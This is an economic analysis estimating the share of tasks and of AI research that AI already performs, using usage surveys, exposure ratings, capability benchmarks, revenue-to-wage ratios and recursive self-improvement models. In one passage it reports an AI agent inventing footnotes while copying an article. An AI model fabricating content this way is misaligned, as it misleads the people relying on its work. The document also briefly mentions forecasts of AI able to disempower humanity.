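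Users' own opinions are a poor substitute. Enterprise DNA (2026), a data training company, reports that the June edition of the Economic Index includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, roughly half of whom said AI could already handle at least half of their work tasks. These people had chosen to use Claude, and they were judging what AI could do rather than how much they used it for. The timing of a sample also affects which tasks appear in it. In the same edition, Anthropic (2026) finds that tasks from lower-paid occupations make up a smaller share of work conversations at night and on weekends than during normal working hours.

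### The range that usage data support

Usage data support estimates of the affected share from about 14 to 43 percent of all tasks. The low end comes from observed exposure, which gives less weight to uses where AI assists a worker. The high end counts every task for which at least a fifth of workers use AI. Better data would narrow this range only if researchers also agreed on a cutoff for counting a task as affected.

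The performed share depends less on definitions and plausibly ranges from about 1.4 to 8 percent. The best single estimate is about 5 percent, because it is based on reported working time and doesn't require a cutoff for which tasks count as affected. If half of that use is automation, as in Claude's chat data, AI does about 2.5 percent of American work with little help. This is close to the 1.8 to 3.0 percent of working hours that AI would save under Korinek and colleagues' assumptions. Weighting by pay would probably raise these figures too.

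## What exposure ratings and capability tests show

Usage data cover only the work people have already given to AI, but a capability curve such as Davidson's needs an estimate of what AI could do. Some researchers read task descriptions and rate how much of each task AI could do. Others give AI systems the work itself and ask people who know the job to judge the results. The ratings imply that AI could do work that earns 20 to 48 percent of American labour income. In tests, the best systems produce acceptable work on from 16 percent of freelance projects to more than 70 percent of short written tasks.

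### Rating tasks from their descriptions

The best-known ratings come from Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and her colleagues, who first published them in 2023. They asked human raters and a language model whether AI could at least halve the time a worker needs for each task in O*NET. According to *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026), they estimated that about 80 percent of American workers have jobs in which AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks. The measure of observed exposure in the previous section uses the same ratings.

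The 80 percent is a poor guide to automation, because it includes workers for whom AI only speeds up a tenth of the job.

Eloundou and colleagues also sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each AI could complete at high quality. This second rating is closer to what a growth model needs. Arnon combines it with American wage data in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. He counts a task as exposed if AI could do at least half of it, and estimates that 40 percent of labour income is exposed. The exposed share is 75.5 percent in office and administrative occupations and 2.6 percent in building cleaning and maintenance. AI could do 90 to 99 percent of the work in more than a quarter of jobs, but all of it in only about 1 percent.

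The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used the same categories in 2024 and got 20 percent. Arnon attributes the difference to how he and Acemoglu each turn the categories into numbers. Eloundou and colleagues had given the categories evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1 to compare them with other measures. Acemoglu left out the category scored 0.5 because he took the score to mean that AI could do half of the task, but the category covers tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90 percent.

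| Weights used | AI could do under 50% | 50–90% | 90–99% | 100% | Exposed share of labour income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 20% |
| Eloundou and colleagues' scores | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 38% |
| Arnon | 0 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1 | 40% |
| Arnon, with the lowest category added | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1 | 48% |

The table also allows an estimate that neither author gives. Since so few jobs are in the 100 percent category, nearly all of Acemoglu's 20 percent must come from tasks he weighted at 0.75. These tasks therefore earn about 0.20 / 0.75, or 27 percent, of labour income. Of the figures from these ratings, this one is closest to Davidson's test, because AI could do at least nine tenths of each task. But the raters did not consider the AI's cost or how long a firm would need to set it up, and they judged written descriptions without watching AI attempt the work.

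### From exposed tasks to Acemoglu's 4.6 percent

Acemoglu expects AI to affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years. He multiplies the exposed share by the fraction of exposed tasks that firms would find worth automating:

$$0.20\times0.23=0.046$$

Arnon uses the same 23 percent and gets just under 10 percent of GDP, which he expects to rise to about 15 percent over two decades. So changing only the weights on Eloundou's categories doubles the result.

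The 23 percent is the weaker of the two inputs because it comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm may have to install cameras and train a system for its own products. A language model needs much less preparation for many office tasks, so the fraction of tasks that is profitable to automate could be much higher. The same vision study found that firms would automate only 49 percent of tasks even if the AI systems were free, according to Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga. Using 49 percent instead of 23 would raise Acemoglu's figure to about 10 percent and Arnon's to about 20 percent.

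Using Acemoglu's 4.6 percent as a starting share would be a mistake, although it falls between Davidson's zero and GATE's 10 percent. The figure describes the end of a ten-year period, so on his own reasoning the share at the beginning should be lower. It also counts tasks that AI makes cheaper, whether or not a person still does part of them. Arnon estimates that current tools save about 25 percent of labour costs on average, so most of the labour cost remains.

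Such a forecast can be far from a starting value, as Arnon's projections show. His 10 percent is the level he expects after firms have adopted AI wherever it is profitable. For 2025, he estimates that AI added 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth. If AI saves 25 percent of labour costs on the tasks it affects, and labour accounts for about 60 percent of those tasks' total cost, then AI reached tasks making up only another 0.07 percent of GDP that year.

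The forecast may also be too low. Acemoglu assumed that AI's capabilities would stay the same, but they have improved. By early 2026, workers were already using AI in about 5 percent of their hours (see the previous section). Hours of AI use are a looser measure than tasks made cheaper by AI, but 4.6 percent looks cautious with most of the ten years still to come.

### Where the ratings disagree

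Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite a comparison of seven exposure measures that found the least agreement on the most exposed occupations. Those occupations matter most for a starting share because they contain the tasks that AI would take over first.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga think the measures give different results because each combines separate questions into one score. AI may be able to reason through a task that also requires manual work, or that the law reserves for a licensed professional. They therefore had three language models rate 23,850 pairs of tasks and work activities separately for cognitive difficulty, physical demands and regulation. Diagnosing a faulty heating system, for example, takes more judgment than repairing it but no physical work. A single score for "diagnose and repair heating systems" hides this difference.

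Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that 40.2 percent of American labour time, weighted by economic value, goes to tasks that are within AI's cognitive abilities, entirely digital, and free of professional or legal barriers. Professional standards, regulation and the need for a morally responsible person block another 19.6 percent. The first figure is close to Arnon's 40 percent largely by coincidence. Arnon adds up the parts of tasks that AI could complete, while Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga count whole tasks on which AI could save at least half of a worker's time.

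Ratings can also differ widely from actual use. In computer and mathematical occupations, Eloundou's ratings imply that AI could speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Massenkoff and McCrory found significant use of Claude on only 33 percent. Slow adoption explains part of this gap. Errors in the ratings may explain some of it too, but usage data can't show how much each contributes.

American ratings are even less reliable for the world economy, which both Davidson and Epoch AI model. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to rate 18,797 tasks under the conditions of each of 124 countries. A task counts as exposed if existing technology could economically take over more than a trivial part of the labour. The exposed share runs from 3.3 percent of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. When local conditions replace American ones, 43.2 percent of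 the ratings in low-income countries change from exposed to not exposed, compared with 6.7 percent in high-income countries.

Garg and colleagues include all automation, so their shares are too high for a model of AI alone. AI plays a material part in about 35 percent of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and in more than 70 percent in the richest. That would put AI-related exposure in South Sudan at about 1 percent of tasks. The language model's judgments have some outside support, since they improve predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of the 23 European countries where Garg and colleagues tested them.

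### Giving AI the work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested AI on a far wider range of occupations than anyone had before. They started with O*NET tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10 percent of a worker's time. For each task they wrote up to two examples, with all the necessary information in the prompt, and had five AI models answer each one. People with experience of the work then scored the answers from 1 to 9 according to what a manager would think of them. A 7 means the manager could use the answer without edits, though it is only minimally sufficient, an 8 means average quality, and a 9 means better than an average worker.

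The first results, in March 2026, covered more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 evaluations. Mertens and colleagues estimated that leading models' success rate on tasks that take a person three to four hours rose from about 50 percent in mid-2024 to about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The July version covers more than 6,000 tasks and 60,000 evaluations. In that version, the estimated success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60 percent to more than 70 percent over the same period. The newest models in the study are now a year old. If the trend has continued, the best models of late 2026 would succeed on about 77 percent of these hour-and-a-half tasks.

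OpenAI's GDPval compares AI's work with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 had matched the experts by February 2026 and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did even better. Although OpenAI paid hundreds of experts to make the tasks realistic, Epoch AI considers GDPval a poor leading indicator of automation, because AI reached the human standard without much visible effect on the economy.

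The Remote Labor Index is a much harder test made up of 240 freelance projects, such as an animated advertisement or a floor plan with rendered views of the rooms. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI receives the client's brief and input files, and evaluators compare its work with the professional's. AI succeeds only if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good.

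The best system completed 2.5 percent of projects when the index appeared in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a slightly earlier figure of 16.1 percent for Fable 5.

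Better models account for only part of this rapid progress. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer systems better tools, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised drafts. It raised the spending limit per project from 30 dollars to 50, and to 150 for Fable 5. The sample is also small, with about 38 successes in 240 projects producing the score of 15.8 percent. Even if those projects were a random sample of such work, the true rate could be roughly 11 to 20 percent.

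### Why the results range from 16 percent to more than 70 percent

Much of the difference comes from how good an answer must be to count as a success. Across all 41 models, Mertens and colleagues found that 60 percent of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7 percent were at least of average quality, and 27 percent were better than an average worker's. Raising the standard from minimally sufficient to better than average therefore cuts the success rate by more than half. These averages include small and old models, so the best current systems would meet each standard more often.

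The Remote Labor Index requires work as good as a paid professional's, which is probably closest to the second or third of these levels. But even at the highest level, the average model in the MIT study did better than Fable 5 did on freelance projects, so quality cannot be the whole explanation.

The number of steps in a project does not seem to be the main reason projects are harder. If it were, longer projects should fail more often. An AI that gets each step right 85 percent of the time, for example, would complete a ten-step project only 20 percent of the time. But the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer, and in the MIT study the success rate fell only from 60 to about 53 percent for tasks ten times as long.

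METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, found that length has a much stronger effect on success in software and research tasks. On METR's curve, the same increase in length would lower the success rate from 60 to about 34 percent. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task explains the difference, since METR's tasks usually have one correct solution. A modeller who used METR's curve for all office work would probably count too many short tasks and too few long ones as automated.

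The form of the work seems to matter more than its length. The MIT tasks require a written answer of at most 700 words. Freelance projects often require video, audio or 3D models, which AI has to produce with professional software. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6 percent of failures, incomplete work in 35.7 percent, and corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files in 17.6 percent. A fifth of cognitive work could pass Davidson's test while including little video, audio or 3D work, so the index may understate what AI can do in an ordinary office.

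The tests also supply context that workers normally have to find. Mertens and colleagues put everything AI needs in the prompt, and they warn that doing the same in a real firm may be difficult, costly or illegal. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make a similar objection to GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. They expect higher scores to go with more useful AI, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

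An Epoch AI researcher tried AI agents on three tasks from their job in early 2026, and none of the results was usable. Claude Code rebuilt the website for the GATE model, but many of the rebuilt version's predictions were far from the real model's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still had so many small errors after about forty comments that the researcher would rather have started again. Two different agents failed to copy a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, and one of them invented the footnotes.

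Three tasks from one job are weak evidence, and the models tested are no longer current. AI has since improved most clearly at operating a computer, the skill that the copying task required. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the company's latest model scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, up from 65.7 percent for its predecessor. This is OpenAI's own figure, and a score on prepared tasks is a poor guide to how often an agent would make up a footnote.

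| Test | What AI receives | Standard for success | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A self-contained professional task | Comparison with an expert's work | Level with experts, February 2026 |
| MIT study, tasks of about 1.5 hours | A written task with all information supplied | Minimally sufficient without edits | Over 70%, best models of late 2025 |
| MIT study, all tasks and models | The same | Better than an average worker | 27% |
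| Remote Labor Index | A whole project with the client's brief and files | At least as good as the paid professional's work | 15.8%, July 2026 |

### What an average success rate hides

A success rate of 70 percent could mean that AI always succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and never on the rest, or that it succeeds seven times out of ten on every task. In Davidson's model, where AI either can or cannot do a task, the share would be 70 percent in the first case and possibly zero in the second.

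Mertens and colleagues report that the best models averaged 80 percent success only on tasks of up to about five minutes. Hardly any tasks in the study are that short, and most take one to ten hours. An employer who chose tasks only by length and insisted on 80 percent success would automate almost nothing. But employers know much more about a task than its length, and could pick out the ones on which AI rarely fails.

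Failures also cost money. Fable 5 fails on about five out of six freelance projects, so at the spending limit of 150 dollars per project, it could use up to about 950 dollars of computing for each one it completes. The average project cost the client 633 dollars. Actual spending was often below the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to check the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI as the judge instead, the AI accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 percent. AI that completes a sixth of projects therefore may not pass the "readily automate" test even on that sixth, unless the client can tell in advance which projects will succeed.

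### Turning a success rate into a share of tasks

Mertens and colleagues caution against reading their success rates as shares of work that firms could automate. The March version explains that the sample probably has too many occupations that are easy to survey, the prompts supply the necessary information, and the study leaves out the cost of deploying AI. A success rate also applies only to the kind of work tested, so estimating a share of all work starts with multiplying the rate by that work's share of the economy.

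Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's 40.2 percent of labour time can stand in for the text-based part of work. With a success rate of 70 percent, the result is

$$0.402\times0.70\approx0.28$$

AI could then produce a minimally sufficient result for tasks that take up 28 percent of American labour time. The two groups of tasks do not match exactly, because the MIT sample includes written parts of mostly physical jobs and the 40.2 percent includes digital work that is not text. The calculation also assumes that AI is equally likely to succeed across all of this work.

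The next step is a discount for reliability. Suppose that an employer will hand over a task only if AI succeeds at least 95 percent of the time. If the average is 70 percent, at most 0.70 / 0.95, or 74 percent, of tasks can meet that standard, and they do so only if AI never succeeds on the others. At the other extreme, AI succeeds 70 percent of the time on every task and none of them qualifies. If *r* is the fraction of text-based tasks that meet the employer's standard, the share AI could take over is

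$$0.402\times r,\qquad 0\le r\le 0.74$$

This gives a range from zero to 30 percent of labour time. The published averages can't narrow it because they don't show how success varies across tasks. If AI is reliable on a fifth of the tasks (a guess) and succeeds about 64 percent of the time on the rest, the average is still 70 percent and the share is 8 percent.

Using the Remote Labor Index instead gives a similar number. If AI could complete 15.8 percent of all digital work to a professional standard, its share of labour time would be 0.402 × 0.158, or about 6 percent. This calculation adjusts for quality but not for reliability, and it wrongly treats freelance design and video work as typical of office work.

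Not every employer needs 95 percent reliability. If checking an answer takes a fifth of the time that the task would take a person, and a failed answer means doing the task from scratch, then AI with a success rate of 70 percent still saves half of the labour:

$$0.70-0.20=0.50$$

Applying this to all the text-based work would save about 20 percent of American labour time, before subtracting the cost of the AI and of gathering the information it needs. A person would still be involved in every instance. A model that counts labour saved could therefore start at 20 percent, while a model that counts only what AI can do alone would start at 8 percent on the same test results.

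If all the text-based work is in cognitive occupations, 8 percent of labour time is about 13 percent of cognitive work. To reach Davidson's milestone of one-fifth of cognitive work, AI would have to be reliable on about 31 percent of the text-based tasks. A study could measure the share of tasks on which AI is reliable directly, by giving it many examples of each task and reporting how many tasks it almost never fails. The MIT study has at most two examples of each task.

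## Revenue and the wage bill

Capability tests give estimates from zero to about 30 percent for the share of American labour time that AI could take over. Davidson used a simpler check in 2023, reasoning that if AI could profitably take over much of the world's work, its economic impact should already be visible.

Davidson put AI's impact at under 100 billion dollars a year. World labour income was about 50 trillion dollars, half of world output, so 1 percent of it was about 500 billion. Because AI's impact was less than a fifth of that, he concluded that AI could not readily automate even 1 percent of tasks. By the same calculation, 6 percent of tasks is worth about 3 trillion dollars a year and 20 percent about 10 trillion.

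Davidson had no direct measure of AI's impact. He cited estimates of AI revenue of 10 to 100 billion dollars a year, but did not know how reliable they were. He also noted that revenue might be smaller than AI's effect on output.

### The same calculation in late 2026

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 16.96 billion dollars, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which reports on the company's amended share prospectus. OpenAI's was 10 billion, a figure that The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes to an unnamed person. At that rate, the two companies take in about 108 billion dollars a year. World output was 118 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If workers still receive half, their income is 59 trillion, and the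 ratio in billions of dollars is

$$\frac{4\times(16.96+10)}{59{,}000}\approx 0.0018$$

or 0.18 percent. Two companies now take in more than Davidson's upper limit for the impact of all AI, but their revenue is still less than a fifth of 1 percent of the world's wages.

Earlier reports implied a higher figure. In September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. That revenue and the $65 billion Anthropic had announced in July came to about 0.3 percent of Davidson's original $50 trillion. Nine days after *Scoop*, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) lowered the OpenAI figure to $50 billion.

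Such annualised figures scale up a short recent period to a full year. *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董, 2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, relays a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed 9 billion dollars when its actual revenue for 2025 was about 4.6 billion. But a fast-growing company's yearly total reflects its size several months earlier, so multiplying the latest quarter's revenue by four is a reasonable compromise.

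Adding cloud companies' sales would count some revenue twice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue (Collins, *Anthropic, First Read*, 2026), while OpenAI counts only its own share of what its partners sell.

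Wages should be compared with everything customers pay, so OpenAI's reported revenue, which leaves out its partners' share, is too low. Investors who tried to put the two companies' revenue on the same basis lacked the information to do so. The adjustment to Anthropic's figure would be small. In 2025 it paid Amazon and Google about 16 cents of each dollar of sales made through them, according to Infobae's *El crecimiento de Anthropic tiene una cara oculta* (2026), or about 8 cents per dollar of its total sales. The adjustment for OpenAI could be larger. If its partners kept an amount equal to the revenue OpenAI reports, the total would rise from 0.18 to 0.25 percent of world labour income.

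The total also leaves out other developers. Most are too small to matter, since Stanford HAI puts annual revenue at under half a billion dollars each for xAI and Mistral. Google could matter more, but its AI sales are mixed in with the rest of its business.

Different estimates of the pay for cognitive work change the result modestly. If cognitive work earns 62.4 percent of all pay, as its share of American employment suggests, revenue is 0.29 percent of the pay for cognitive work. Anthropic's prospectus values the work of knowledge workers at over 40 trillion dollars a year, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. Using 40 trillion dollars would make the figure 0.27 percent, but that value is the company's own claim and is hard to verify.

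### What a low price does to the result

Dividing revenue by wages gives the share of tasks only if AI costs as much as the people it replaces. A more general formula is

$$f=\frac{q\,R}{p\,W}$$

Here *f* is the share of tasks, weighted by pay, *R* is AI revenue and *W* is labour income. The term *q* is the fraction of revenue that pays for work people would otherwise have done, and *p* is what buyers spend on AI for each dollar of wages it replaces.

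Suppose a lawyer charges 200 dollars to review a contract and AI does it for 20. Each dollar of AI revenue then replaces ten dollars of wages. If all AI work were priced this way, revenue equal to 0.3 percent of labour income would correspond to 3 percent of tasks. The newer figure of 0.18 percent would correspond to 1.8 percent.

This assumes that buyers order only as many reviews as lawyers used to do. If the price falls to a tenth and the elasticity of substitution is one half, they order about 3.2 times as many. Spending then falls to about a third of the old wages instead of a tenth, and revenue of 0.3 percent corresponds to just under 1 percent of tasks. Epoch AI used the same relationship to infer GATE's starting share from spending on computing.

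| Price of AI's work, relative to the wage | Share of tasks if the amount of work stays the same | Share of tasks at an elasticity of one half |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| One half | 0.37% | 0.26% |
| One quarter | 0.73% | 0.37% |
| One tenth | 1.8% | 0.58% |
| One twentieth | 3.7% | 0.82% |
| One hundredth | 18% | 1.8% |

If all revenue pays for replaced work, as in the table, Davidson's argument is weaker today than the small ratio of revenue to wages suggests. If the amount of work also stays the same, the share is above 1 percent at any price below about 18 cents per dollar of wages.

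### How low the price might be

Competition could lower prices a lot. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 2.4 billion dollars on serving customers and took in 16.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If rivals forced its prices down to that cost, the same work would bring in about 15 cents for every dollar it brings in now.

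Prices are already falling. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs customers about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, aimed at work such as invoice processing and data entry, costs half as much as two of the company's other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A modeller who tracked automation by revenue alone could mistake such price cuts for a decline in automation.

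The usage surveys allow a rough estimate of what buyers pay for the labour AI saves. Around the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had annualised revenue of 25 and 19 billion dollars respectively, according to Stanford HAI. If between half and all of this revenue came from the United States, where labour income is about 18 trillion dollars, Americans spent 0.12 to 0.24 percent of labour income on these companies' AI. The survey of working hours from about the same time, combined with the productivity gains Korinek and colleagues assume, implies that AI saved 1.8 to 3.0 percent of working hours. Buyers therefore paid about 4 to 14 cents for each dollar of labour saved.

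At that price, worldwide revenue in the third quarter of 2026 corresponds to 1.3 to 4.5 percent of work. One tenth of the wage is therefore a plausible guess, although including sales by other AI companies would raise the estimate. The price comes from the usage data, so the calculation's agreement with those data is not independent evidence.

Buyers keep the difference between what AI is worth to them and what they pay. Stanford HAI reports a study that asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The answers imply a benefit of $172 billion a year, far more than American AI revenue. Even if all of that benefit came from work, it would equal only about 1 percent of American labour income. The average answer was $125 and the median was $11.40, so a few users account for much of the total.

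Stanford HAI also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 3 percent of the total social returns from major technologies. This figure cannot convert revenue into a share of tasks, because it applies to returns, and most of an AI company's revenue pays for computing, staff and other costs. Anthropic made an operating loss of 567 million dollars in the third quarter. Dividing 108 billion dollars of revenue by 3 percent would give 3.6 trillion, or 6 percent of world labour income, which is the level at which investment accelerates in Davidson's model, but this would wrongly treat all of the revenue as returns.

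### Leisure, assistance and free use

Some revenue has nothing to do with work. People also pay for ChatGPT to plan holidays or settle arguments, and OpenAI now sells advertising in it. Non-work revenue is probably a smaller share of Anthropic's total. Much of the company's growth comes from businesses that use Claude for software and office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). If all of Anthropic's revenue and half of OpenAI's comes from work uses, *q* is about 0.81, which lowers every share in the table by about a fifth.

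Assistance has a larger effect on a strict count of automation. If half of the labour that AI saves comes from helping workers, a strict count includes only the other half.

Free use, by contrast, can make revenue understate how much work AI has automated. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people, or 8.5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it. Some of the others use it at work, where it may save labour without producing revenue. ChatGPT's developers also use AI themselves, which brings in no sales.

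### Capability can run ahead of revenue

Revenue reflects what people pay AI to do, while Davidson's test is about what AI could readily do, a difference he recognises. He expects AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, but thinks the deployment of well-aligned AI would take about ten years to grow from 20 percent to more than 95 percent of economic tasks.

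He also gives a 15 percent chance that AI's economic impact will stay below 3 trillion dollars a year until AI is able to disempower humanity. Three trillion dollars corresponds to about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, but he expects AI to be able to perform more than 60 percent of them by then. So on his view, AI could be able to do most cognitive tasks while still having a small economic impact.

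Inferring AI's capability from its impact works best when AI has changed little for several years, because firms have then had time to find the profitable uses. That was hardly true in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and it is not true now. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that existing customers spend roughly nine times as much as they did a year earlier. Better models explain some of this growth, and firms finding more uses for AI they already had explains some, but we can't tell from revenue alone how much each contributed.

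If both companies kept growing by nearly 50 percent a quarter, as they did in the third quarter, their revenue would reach 1 percent of world labour income around the end of 2027, before any adjustment for price. That pace may not last. Anthropic had grown by more than 140 percent in the second quarter, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation.

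A shortage of chips also holds revenue down. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply. In Davidson's terms, AI may be able to perform some tasks before there are enough chips to automate them across the economy, which could delay his 20 percent milestone.

### What productivity statistics add

Productivity statistics offer a check on the upper end of these estimates. Suppose that AI replaces 1.8 percent of labour at a tenth of its cost, in an economy where labour receives 60 percent of income. The saving is worth about 1 percent of output:

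$$0.018\times(1-0.1)\times0.6\approx0.01$$

Spread over three years, this adds about a third of a percentage point to annual productivity growth. Statisticians would struggle to distinguish so small an increase from ordinary fluctuations. If AI had replaced 20 percent of labour at the same price, the saving would be about 11 percent of output, or more than three and a half points a year. Total factor productivity in American private business has grown by 1.2 percent a year since 1950, so a change of that size would be easy to detect.

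Stanford HAI describes the evidence on economy-wide productivity as early and mixed. That evidence is compatible with AI doing 1 or 2 percent of work, or somewhat more, but counts strongly against 20 percent.

Studies of particular tasks find gains of 14 to 15 percent in customer support, 26 percent in software development and 50 percent in marketing output. Gains of this size in the 5 percent of working hours in which workers use AI would raise average output per hour by about 0.7 to 2.5 percent. The lower end is more likely, because Stanford HAI finds the largest gains in structured work with easily measured results and smaller gains in tasks that need deeper reasoning.

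Official output statistics also miss most of the benefit people get from free AI, so AI could be saving somewhat more labour than they show. These statistics can limit only estimates of the work AI already does, because a task that AI could readily automate but people still do adds nothing to measured productivity.

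## The share of AI research already automated

Revenue and productivity statistics cannot show how much AI contributes to AI research. AI companies' own use of AI brings in no sales, and their researchers are a tiny part of the workforce. But these researchers' work determines how fast AI improves, so a model in which AI speeds up research needs a second starting share, the fraction of AI research that AI already does.

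An error in the share of AI research already automated can move arrival dates further than an equal error in the economy-wide share. Suppose AI takes over a tenth of the work and people spend the time they save on the rest. Across the whole economy, this raises output by about 11 percent, but only a small part of the extra income pays for chips and AI research. Within AI research, the whole gain goes into better AI, which can then take over more of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) leave economic feedback out of their main calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, partly because they expect it to work more slowly than feedback within AI research.

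Davidson expects that by the time AI can readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks worldwide, it will be able to automate more than 20 percent of AI research. He expects this because code provides plenty of training data and AI research seldom involves handling physical objects. Researchers also know their own tasks well and face few legal barriers to automating them. Even so, AI does almost no research at the start of his best-guess run.

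The two shares could also diverge. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. For example, AI could become very good at making training code run faster while improving slowly at most office work.

### How later models set the value

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses an estimate of how much AI speeds up research instead of the share of research already automated. The group forecasts when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and it calls AI this capable an Automated Coder. In the 2025 model, the group moved its forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, largely because it lowered its estimates of how much AI speeds up research before that point.

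In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project added a method that starts from the present speed-up in coding, *u*₀. The excess over one doubles every *d* months until the speed-up reaches the level of an Automated Coder, *u*<sub>AC</sub>. The wait is then

$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, puts the present speed-up at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the final speed-up at 20, which gives a wait of about 21 months. If the present speed-up were 1.5, the wait would be 5 months longer.

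Kokotajlo's evidence for the present speed-up ranges from 1.04 to 4. He treats the low figure, from a study by METR, as something like a lower bound. The high figure is the average speed-up that Anthropic's employees estimated in the spring of 2026. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research labour. Kokotajlo's estimate of the speed-up's doubling time draws on two Anthropic surveys, in which the estimated speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the later one is a geometric mean, so some of the increase may come from the change in method. His doubling time is longer than the surveys imply, partly because he defers to other forecasters, including Greenblatt, who think the speed-up is growing more slowly.

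A speed-up can be converted into a share with the rule in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In that model, people work only on the tasks AI cannot do, and no task can make up for less of another. If AI has automated a fraction *f* of the tasks, *L* researchers do as much as *L*/(1 − *f*) researchers did before. Software efficiency *S* then grows according to

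$$\dot S=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\,\zeta}\,S^{\,1-\beta}$$

where *C* is computing power. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) measure how much labour and computing matter, and β (beta) measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. By this rule, Kokotajlo's doubling of coding speed means that AI does half of the coding work, and a speed-up of 20 means that it does 95 percent.

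Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate the effects of automation shares they chose themselves. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. Growth becomes explosive if the feedback between research sectors and the extra research funding from higher output together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Because the 100 percent share for software research is an assumption, it doesn't show how much was automated in 2026.

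### A condition without a starting share

Cunningham and colleagues set no starting share at all. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. The answer depends on how much each further improvement in AI adds to research. Their condition is

$$r\times e\times k>1$$

The first factor, *r*, is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows by 1 percent. They set it at 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor, *k*, is the number of points AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. It is about 6.5. The condition therefore holds if *e*, the increase in research effort from one more point on the index, is at least 15 percent.

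They estimate the actual gain at 9 percent per point, by spreading the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. A twofold speed-up would give only 4 percent per point. To average 15 percent per point, AI would have had to make research more than nine times as productive.

This average covers a period when the gain per point was probably rising, so the latest value could be higher. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

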